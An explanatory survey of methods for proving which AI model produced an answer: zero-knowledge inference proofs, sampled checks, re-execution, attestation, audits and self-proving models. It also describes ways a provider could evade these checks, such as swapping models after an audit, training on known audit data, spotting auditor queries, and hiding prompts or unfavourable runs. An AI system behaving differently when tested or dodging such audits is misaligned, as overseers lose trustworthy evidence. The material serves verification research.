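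*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* applies *recursion* to a version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The prover splits each matrix into small segments and proves each one, then repeatedly replaces pairs of proofs with a single proof that both are valid, until only one remains. This final proof is the same size however large the model is. The prover can also reuse its proofs about the weights for later questions.

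Two systems from late 2026, FlashProve and *Sable*, handle large models at practical speeds. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves answers by Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 401 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The table gives the speeds of the main systems, and its FlashProve figures come from *Sable*. Xia and colleagues take their figures for Attestable, a commercial system, from the vendor's announcement.

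| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (0.12 billion weights) | server without GPU | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s to check |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (0.27 billion) | server without GPU | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s to check |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 | 135 MiB, 19 s to check |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | one H100 GPU | 53 | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
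| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion, 16 active) | one H100 GPU | 111 | 18.8 MB |

The speeds are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in security level, precision, input length and what they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the one token that follows it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. A *Sable* proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the stopping point.

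A *Sable* proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Xia and colleagues attribute such overheads partly to hardware. The units that make GPUs fast at AI work multiply small, low-precision numbers, and provers barely used them until recently. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, and there are far more of these than weights. For the 16,384-token sequence, *Sable* commits to about 600 billion numbers, too many to fit in the machine's memory, so it processes the model layer by layer.

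### What these systems ask outsiders to assume

The systems differ in where their public parameters come from and in which mathematical assumptions they make:

| System | Setup | Soundness | Expected to survive quantum computers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | transparent | computational (hash function) | plausibly | yes |
| *Sable* | transparent | computational (hash function) | plausibly | no |
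| NanoZK | transparent | computational (discrete logarithms, hash function) | no | yes |
| ZK-DeepSeek | probably transparent | computational (discrete logarithms, hash function) | no | yes |
| zkLLMPoT (for training) | transparent | computational (discrete logarithms) | no | yes |

ZK-DeepSeek, the modified DeepSeek-V3, probably needs no trusted setup, but its paper contradicts itself on this. The paper lists "no trusted setup" as a feature but also describes an updatable structured reference string, which usually means that somebody once held a secret. The best-known commitment with such a secret needs a bilinear map, and the pair of curves used for the proofs has no usable one. The string is therefore most likely a list of random points that nobody has to trust.

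zkGPT, DeepProve and OpenLLM are arguments too. The same sumcheck prover can work with very different commitments, as Xia and colleagues point out, so the word "sumcheck" on a product tells a customer nothing about its setup or its resistance to quantum computers. zkGPT calculates with numbers from a standard elliptic curve, which suggests a commitment that a quantum computer could break.

Someone with a quantum computer could forge new proofs in the curve-based systems, but old commitments that were perfectly hiding would still conceal the weights.

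Each *Sable* proof reveals a little about the weights, and its paper estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. It is therefore meant for models with public weights. FlashProve is zero-knowledge in the random oracle model, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. With 24 windows per batch, one H100 would reach that limit in almost five years, and 1,000 H100s would reach it in less than two days. The provider would then need a new commitment, and outsiders would need a proof that it contains the same weights.

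A computer has checked the mathematical proofs, written in the Lean language, that FlashProve is sound and zero-knowledge. The programs that make and check FlashProve's proofs have only gone through ordinary testing, so a programming error could still let a false claim pass.

### Proofs about training

Training consists of many steps, each of which runs the model, calculates how to improve the weights and adjusts them slightly. The Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues review, handles language models with 3 to 13 billion weights by proving only *low-rank fine-tuning*, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Proving a step still takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running it.

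In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the developer prove the trained model's score on a test, rather than prove the training steps. An auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts medical text, and the developer commits to the trained weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer can't train on them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, but the proof doesn't show which data or method the developer used.

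For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 512 tokens of test text, the proofs take 41 to 59 seconds to generate on an A100 GPU, are 17 to 20 MiB long, and take less than half a second to check. For 13 billion weights, generation time rises to 131 seconds. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, once per model. These totals are estimates for a complete audit, which Liang and colleagues obtained by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results.

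### Checking only a sample

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs much less computation. The provider runs the model and commits to the output of every neuron by sending the root of a Merkle tree. The verifier picks random paths from the model's output back to its input, and the provider reveals the values and weights needed to check them. On Llama-2-7B, the provider commits in 5.8 milliseconds and the verifier checks a proof in 12.4 milliseconds. For the same model, zkLLM takes 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. The sampled proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

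A provider who tampers with only a few neurons may escape a single check. If each check has a 1% chance of catching the tampering, the chance of escaping 500 independent checks is about 0.7%. That risk may be enough to deter a company that faces a large penalty, but someone who depends on one particular answer gets little assurance from a single check.

The method also relies on the observation that models that behave differently have clearly different internal values. Its inventors tried several ways of faking those values for Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, and none worked. A better attack might work, since faking the values doesn't require solving a hard mathematical problem.

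The verifier has to choose the paths after the provider commits. Deriving the paths from a hash would be unsafe, because the provider could keep retrying in private until it got paths that would not expose cheating. Someone who reads the record later therefore has to trust that the verifier and the provider did not agree on the paths beforehand. Each proof also reveals some of the weights, so the method is poorly suited to a secret model.

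Wang proposes checking only some of the layers, starting with those where errors affect the output most. Checking half the layers this way covers about 71% of the model's total sensitivity to errors, compared with 61% for a random half. A provider who knows which layers the auditor will skip can cheat in those layers.

### Running the model again

A second party with the weights can repeat the computation, but different hardware rounds differently, so an honest repeat may not match exactly. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) therefore has the provider store a fingerprint of the model's internal values that tolerates small differences and takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the check caught every substitution and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. Checking is faster than generating the reply because the checker can process all the reply's tokens at once.

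For a secret model, only someone the provider has given the weights to can do this, and everyone else must trust that person. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the checkers are other computers in a paid network, and they can't tell whether a task is a new request or a check of another computer's work. Under the network's payments and penalties, no participant can gain by cheating alone, unless a false answer is worth more to the provider than the penalty.

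*Refereed delegation* works if at least one of two servers is honest. Both run the same model and commit to all their intermediate results. If their answers differ, a referee asks for their results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they began to disagree, and so on. With a million steps, the referee finds the first disputed step in about 20 questions and repeats only that one. Both servers need the weights and must round in exactly the same way. If they collude, they can give the same wrong answer without the referee detecting it.

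Two servers can also keep a customer's question secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes how to do this for a model with public weights, so that neither server learns the question. The customer checks the answer with information that the model's owner posted alongside the weights. For Llama 2-70B, a phone would need to store 179 megabytes instead of 140 gigabytes, and the servers do no more work than for an ordinary request. The customer must trust the two companies running the servers not to pool what they receive. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) also uses methods for private inference as the basis for checks that need little computation. Neither approach hides the model from the companies that run it.

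### Secure hardware

A secure processor contains a secret signing key that its manufacturer has certified. The processor hashes the software it loads, and can include the model's weights in the hash, which it then signs. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the published one. This process, called *attestation*, adds little overhead to running a model and can keep the weights secret.

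The signing key poses the same risk as the trapdoor in a common reference string, because anyone who extracts it can sign a false report that looks just like a genuine one. The manufacturer can do the same by certifying a key of its own. Attackers have extracted secrets from such processors through side channels, such as small variations in timing or power use.

### What is in use

*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the consultancy noze, reports that providers can already buy attestation. Among proof systems, DeepProve has the most reported use. Its developer, Lagrange Labs, reports more than 12 million proofs and shows live ones on a public website. DeepProve supports GPT-2, Gemma 3 and image models, and support for larger Llama-type models is in development.

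The other proof systems are research software or prototypes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic has released FlashProve's code and describes the work as "intermediate progress". *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is aimed at commercial services and pads every proof to exactly 8 MiB. Its verifier checks a padded proof in 10 milliseconds, but for a test circuit of only 64 rows. The sampling protocol and the two-server scheme are also still experimental.

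Attestation is therefore the most practical choice for a provider that wants to offer some evidence today about a large secret model. But the security promises for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, and the provider being checked usually has the chip in its own building.

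## What a valid proof does not show

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI announced that a future quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else, with fewer resources than previously estimated. It withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations such a computer would run. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that the details might help criminals, but that unsupported estimates could undermine confidence in cryptocurrencies and so amount to an attack in themselves. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits exist. Two weeks later, a security company produced a proof of even better figures, which Google's verification code accepted even though the figures were impossible.

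### What Google proved

The exact claim in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) is that Google has a circuit, with a published hash, that uses at most 1,175 error-corrected qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates and correctly adds points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve for 9,024 test inputs. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. These gates use a lot of a quantum computer's resources, so their number is a common measure of the resources an attack needs.

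The test inputs come from a hash of the secret circuit, as in the Fiat-Shamir transform. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass every test with probability at most 0.99^9,024, or about 2^(−130). An error rate of 1% would make the attack fail at most 1% of the time, so Google did not need to prove more.

Anyone can rewrite a circuit without changing what it does, which produces a new hash and new test inputs. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes how participants in an open circuit-design contest with the same kind of test searched for versions that passed. Retrying cannot realistically hide an error rate of 1%, but if a circuit fails on one input in a thousand, about one version in 8,300 will pass.

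The proof also covers only one addition. A whole attack needs 28 of them and some table lookups, about 81 million Toffoli gates in total. The paper gets from one addition to that total by an ordinary argument, which readers have to check for themselves.

### A valid proof of impossible figures

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains what went wrong. Google's program read a secret file describing a circuit, simulated the circuit on the test inputs, and counted its gates and qubits. The proof showed that this program had run without an error and reported certain figures.

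The program had two kinds of mistake. To save proving time, it skipped a check that the file was well formed, and a malformed file could make the program run Toffoli gates without counting them. It also allowed steps that erase information in ways a quantum circuit cannot. The forged proof reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but the correct count was about six million Toffoli gates, and no quantum circuit can add points on the curve without them.

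The cryptography worked as intended. The statement was that some secret file makes this program finish and report these figures, and it was true because Trail of Bits had such a file. A perfectly sound proof system would also have accepted the proof, because perfect soundness only rules out proofs of false statements. However, the program did not express the claim readers cared about, that a quantum circuit with these figures exists.

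Google patched the program, and Google's scientific claims stood. But before the patch, nobody could have told from a proof alone whether it came from a real circuit or a malformed file. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published its simulator and instructions. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge systems shift trust, here from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. Anyone who relies on a proof about an AI model likewise depends on somebody having examined the program that the proof covers.

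### How long the secret lasted

The circuits stayed secret for about two months, until Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits with similar resource requirements in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, congratulated him the same day. Gidney (2026) wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the key ideas were already in Google's earlier papers, including one from four months before the announcement.

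Gidney argues that such secrets are hard to keep because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it easier to find. He adds that criminals can learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He now thinks that researchers should "just publish openly".

The contest that Long and colleagues describe began in late May, and by late July more than a hundred participants, working with AI agents, had improved on Google's figures. Their best circuit solves a slightly easier task than Google's, so the table gives a version adapted to the full attack.

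| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates per addition | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | no |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | no |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | yes |
| Contest, adapted version | 1,162 | 1.7 million | yes |

Even a zero-knowledge proof reveals that its statement is true, and in this case that was itself useful to anyone looking for another witness.

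### The tested model and the committed model

An AI provider's proof shows that a public program, run on the input x with the weights committed to in C, gives the output y. Even if the program has no mistakes, customers usually want to know more.

Suppose a hospital chooses a medical model for its high test scores, and the provider then commits to a cheaper model instead. The provider can still give a valid proof for every answer, because the proofs connect the answers only to the committed model. In the definitions of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the verifier receives the commitment, the question and the answer, and soundness does not depend on how good the committed model is. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) found that such proofs also do not establish how much computation was done.

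The remedy is to connect the test results to the commitment. In South, Camuto and colleagues' *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), the provider runs a secret model on public test data and proves the model's score. Customers can then check that the proof of the score and the proof of their own answer refer to the same commitment.

If customers receive no proofs with their answers, the company can pass an audit with one model and run another. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, call this the "deployment integrity gap" and cite the Volkswagen cars whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. They suggest closing it with secure hardware that reports which model is running, or with signed logs of every model the company loads. The hardware requires trust in its manufacturer, and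 the logs require trust in whoever signs them. In their framework, even recalibrating the model changes the commitment and invalidates all earlier proofs, so a company that updates its model every week would need weekly audits.

The choice of test data matters as much as the commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that if the provider knows the audit data in advance, a model can score over 99% on that data but less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Every step of the cryptographic audit is correct, but the result is little evidence of how the model will perform for future customers. Of the nine recent audit schemes they examined, six are at least partly vulnerable.

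Like zkLLMPoT, the remedy that Luck and colleagues propose puts the commitment before the choice of test data. The data must also be fresh and independent of the model and its training. A model that errs in 5% of cases would answer 100 such questions without a mistake only about 0.6% of the time. The auditor must keep the questions secret until the commitment is final, and cannot safely reuse questions that the provider has seen. Outsiders have to trust the auditor on both points.

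Some audits check more than accuracy. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), the provider proves that a secret model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The proof groups the model's predictions on reference data by confidence. Of the predictions made with about 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. A large discrepancy alerts the auditor, who might otherwise miss a model that understates its confidence so that the provider can avoid serving certain people. As with accuracy, the result is only as reliable as the reference data.

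### An audit inside secure hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, bring the test, the commitment and the customer's answer together without a zero-knowledge proof:

1. The provider loads the encrypted model into a secure processor, and the auditor loads the encrypted test questions and the program that scores the answers.
2. The processor runs the test and signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log.
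3. When a customer asks a question, a secure processor checks that it is running the model with the recorded hash. It then signs a record linking the model, the score, the question and the answer.

The weights stay hidden from the auditor. The provider never sees the questions, so it cannot prepare for the test, as long as the questions were secret to begin with.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and 12 cents for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as low as fivefold on GPUs with built-in protection.

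Outsiders have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Running the audit on processors from several manufacturers would let each outsider choose which one to trust. But every processor would hold the weights and the test questions, so one insecure design could leak both.

### Different commitments for different people

If a provider shows regulators one commitment and customers another, both groups can receive valid proofs. A public log of commitments exposes this only if customers look up the commitment in their own proofs. The log must also record which product each commitment belongs to and from what date. If a provider could list a hundred commitments under one product name, a customer might find theirs on the log and still not know whether anyone had tested the model behind it.

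The log's operator then becomes the trusted party. The operator could show different entries to different readers unless readers compare what they see or several independent organisations keep copies. Election bulletin boards have the same problem.

### Hidden instructions

A company that runs a chatbot usually gives the model instructions that the customer doesn't see, in addition to the text the customer types. A travel site might tell the model to recommend its partners' hotels. The model would follow this instruction, and the provider could truthfully prove that the committed weights produced the recommendation.

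The proof's value depends on where the hidden text appears in the statement. If the provider treats it as part of the witness, even a perfectly sound proof shows only that *some* hidden text makes the model give this answer. That is true of almost any answer, because the hidden text could be an instruction to repeat that answer word for word.

The provider should therefore commit to the hidden text before customers ask their questions, and the evaluator should test the model with that text in place. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a similar technique for a bank's credit model. A regulator approves a set of inputs, the bank publishes a hash that fixes the set, and each proof shows that its input belongs to the set. A regulator could approve a chatbot's standing instructions in advance, though not its customers' questions. Customers who are not allowed to see the instructions would then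 have to trust the regulator's judgement.

Search results and documents that the provider adds during a conversation are harder to deal with, because nobody can commit to them beforehand. A signature from the website they came from would show that the provider had not written them, but customers would then have to trust the website.

### Proving only the convenient runs

A provider could ask its model a hundred safety questions and publish proofs for only the ninety good answers. Every proof would be valid, but none would reveal the other ten answers.

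The same problem can occur with a single question. Language models usually pick words at random, so the provider can run the model repeatedly and publish the answer it prefers. An answer that comes up once in 500 runs has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000. *Sable* therefore requires a random seed that the provider did not choose. The seed could come from a third party that publishes random numbers after the question is fixed, if outsiders trust that party not to collude with the provider.

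A provider can also save money by proving selectively. It might use the advertised model for 90% of requests and a cheaper one, without proof, for the rest. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response reveals this substitution, and it looks for statistical signs in the text of many responses. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

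*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with proofs. The provider commits to certain internal values for every answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and, after receiving an answer, demands a proof. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check of a dishonest answer has only a 1% chance of exposing it. The auditor then has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider on each query, and a 95% chance of catching it at least once in about 3,000 queries. If every check of a dishonest answer succeeded, 29 queries would be enough. The provider proves so few of its answers that its service slows by less than 1%.

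The method can also expose false bills. Some providers charge for reasoning that the model writes before its answer and that customers never see. If a provider inflates the amount of this reasoning, the answer doesn't show it, but the committed values change.

Guo and colleagues assume that the auditor is honest and that the provider can't recognise its queries. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists benchmark evasion as one way a provider might escape detection, and a provider that recognised the auditor's queries could answer those properly and cheat on others. Random checks are also unlikely to catch rare cheating. If a provider gives a false answer to one important request in a million, 3,000 perfect checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. The customer who made that request needs a proof of their own answer.

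Scaramuzza and colleagues also suggest linking every question and answer in a chain of hashes to show which model is running. The same chain would make it harder to hide runs afterwards, because removing an entry would break it. This requires someone to publish the latest hash regularly and customers to check that their own conversations are in the chain.

### A different kind of arithmetic

Most providers run their models with floating-point numbers, so a proof about a whole-number version of the model does not cover the answers their customers receive.

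According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, converting a model to whole numbers can introduce a relative error of up to one part in a thousand, which is enough to change a decision near a threshold. Suppose a bank approves loans for scores of 0.7 or more, and its ordinary model gives an applicant 0.7003. The whole-number version might give 0.6996. The bank would then have a valid proof that the whole-number version rejects an applicant whom the ordinary model approved.

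Even the floating-point result can vary, because it depends on the order of the additions. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this order often depends on how many requests the server is processing together, so the same question can get a different answer when the server is busier.

*Sable* requires the provider to serve the whole-number model. An alternative is to make floating-point results repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the usual way, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks so that the additions always happen in the same order. It shows the customer only the words that match and corrects the rest. Popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang also include a method for making results repeatable. But repeatability only helps an auditor who has the weights, and outsiders have to trust that auditor. *DiFR* adds that exact comparison works only if both sides use the same hardware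 and software.

Allowing a tolerance avoids this restriction. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows a limited amount of rounding error in each operation of the model. Guo and colleagues have the provider prove how far its internal values were from those of an ideal, full-precision run. Rounding produces a stable pattern of small differences, while a cheaper model or coarser arithmetic produces larger ones. But any tolerance may let a provider make small changes that pass as rounding, and outsiders have to rely on whoever sets the limit.

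### Correct computation, wrong answer

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the dose of a drug, and it answers 50 milligrams when the right dose is 5. The provider can still give a valid proof that the committed weights produced this answer. The answer can be wrong even if the proof system is perfectly sound, the model is the one that was tested, and the input contains no hidden text, because the proof covers only how the answer was computed, not whether the dose is correct.

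A proved test score shows only how accurate a model is on average. A model that is right 99% of the time will still give 10,000 wrong answers in a million, and the proofs that come with those answers look the same as those for correct ones. The score also depends on an answer key, so customers have to trust the experts who wrote it. They can avoid relying on those experts only when an answer includes its own evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check.

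Harm is even harder to put into a statement, because it often depends on who receives the answer and what they do with it. A chemistry explanation that is harmless when given to a student may help a poisoner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of whole companies, with several levels of assurance and confidential access to internal information. Such audits can cover a company's safety practices as well as its models. They also depend on the auditors' competence and independence, and the paper discusses the risks of letting companies pay their own auditors.

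A valid proof can be useful even when the answer is wrong, because it prevents the provider from denying that its model gave the answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a customer could show a regulator the signed record of a bad answer as evidence that the audit had missed something. After an accident involving a self-driving car, the operator could use such a record in court to show which model was driving and that it had passed its audit.

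## Systems that check their own outputs

Suppose a customer asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and the model answers 53. The model might add that it has checked the answer, but that claim is also model output and can be wrong too. The provider could instead prove that a particular checking program approved the answer. The customer then depends on that program, and a mistake in it can let a wrong answer through, as happened with Google's circuit simulator.

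The provider can also send a short calculation with the answer: 212 − 159 = 53, 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor is larger than 53, and 53 is a common divisor. Anyone can check this by hand, without a setup, a commitment to the weights or trust in the provider. The check is perfectly sound, because no calculation of this kind exists for a wrong answer. The witness is the calculation, not the weights, so the provider can publish it and keep the model secret.

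The calculation does not show whether a model produced the answer, or which one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes proofs that an answer is correct from proofs of inference, which certify only that a given model returned it. A customer who only needs the right number does not need a proof of inference.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of such checks. Proving that a program is right on every input is hard, so their *program checkers* test only the answer the user needs. A checker may run the program on the user's input x and on other inputs that it chooses. It almost certainly accepts if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly rejects if the answer for x is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs. The same checker works for every program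 meant to solve the problem, so nobody has to read the program's code.

Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication is a simple example. In the sumcheck example, A had the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B had the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product had the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns a matrix C with 20 in place of the 19. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones, say (1, 0).
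2. It multiplies B by r, which gives (5, 7), and then A by the result, which gives (19, 43).
3. It multiplies C by r, which gives (20, 43).
4. The two results differ, so it rejects C.

The column (1, 1) would also have exposed the error, but (0, 1) and (0, 0) would not. In general, at least half of all columns expose a wrong C. This is because, if C has an error in some column, changing the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. A wrong C has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests with fresh columns. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the 20 tests take about a billion multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing the product.

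The program must not have access to r before it returns C. This is easy to arrange because each person checking C can choose their own r afterwards. They don't have to trust anyone else's random numbers, and the provider doesn't have to answer any questions.

### Models that learn to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to supply the evidence themselves. A *self-proving* model gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier, a program that a person has written for one kind of problem. Two separate guarantees describe how well this works:

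- *Soundness* belongs to the verifier. For every input, every wrong answer and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts with a probability of at most s.
- *Verifiability* belongs to the model. It is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn at random from some distribution.

The experiment uses greatest common divisors. Given the numbers a and b, the model returns an answer y and two integers, m and n. The verifier accepts if y = m × a + n × b and y divides both a and b. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, with m = 1 and n = −1. For 46 and 39, the answer is 1, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The greatest common divisor of a and b always divides m × a + n × b, so any smaller answer fails the first test. Any larger answer fails the second because it cannot divide both numbers. The soundness error s is therefore 0.

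Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They used three methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates examples that contain the answer and a valid proof. *Annotated* examples also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor by repeated division. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs, and the training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. The table gives the results on 1,000 new pairs:

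| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved | Correct but not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% | 20.6% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the last column is the difference between the two before it. In every 1,000 pairs, the best model gives about 14 wrong answers and about 26 right answers that lack a valid proof. The verifier rejects both kinds, so a rejection is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

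The 96% figure is an average over random pairs, so a customer with unusual numbers might see many more failures. Soundness holds for each pair separately and doesn't depend on the model. If the provider secretly switched to a worse model, fewer answers would pass, but the ones that passed would still be right.

Training with verifier feedback took four million steps and more than a month on one GPU, compared with about 75 minutes for an annotated run. The annotated models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their training examples had shown, so they had learned to do more than copy those steps. Amit and colleagues report that verifier feedback has since become a common way to train large language models. When developers use a verifier only in training, however, customers receive answers without evidence and must again rely on the model's average accuracy.

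Each of these models handles one kind of problem and needs a verifier that someone has written and proved sound. Where nobody can do that, researchers sometimes use a second model as the verifier. In the games that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) studies, the verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct. No theorem rules out a high estimate for a clever wrong solution. People also make mistakes when they verify solutions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for these mistakes in its model and points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

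### Mathematics that a computer has checked

AI models already give mathematicians large numbers of answers with proofs. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check uses no random numbers or shared parameters, and anyone with the files and a large enough computer can repeat it. In the terminology of proof systems, the theorem is the statement and the Lean proof is its witness.

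In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with proofs in Lean. The best-known result is a new quantum attack on some of the structured lattice problems that underlie the newer encryption standards. Readers can check whether the theorem is true without trusting Anthropic or learning how its AI found the proof.

The theorem does not establish whether the standards are still safe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, examined this question in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The theorem describes how the computation the attack requires grows as one parameter, n, increases. The standards keep n fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing another parameter. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations,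 vastly more than earlier attacks need. CIRG expects improvements and recommends continuing the move to the new standards.

Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post by Richard DeMillo, contrasts the results with news coverage that described them as cracking advanced encryption. It also points to a list in Anthropic's files of places where the Lean versions differ from the papers. A reader who relies on a particular sentence in one of the papers therefore has to find out whether Lean checked that sentence or a variant.

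### The formal statement

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that a Lean certificate does not show that a statement means what its reader thinks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write it in Lean omits "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the resulting statement is false.

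People would notice that slip quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If nothing can satisfy a theorem's assumption, the theorem is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

Sometimes the Lean code covers less than the paper. OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

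The work of checking a statement depends on its definitions, not on the length of its proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem's statement takes only a few. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, confirms that the statement matches the standard version, although some intermediate results differ from those in the papers they come from. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

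A Lean proof is also weak evidence that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match its written one. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so a gap in the original may go unnoticed. This matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof, but it does not undermine the theorem that Lean checked.

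### The proof checker

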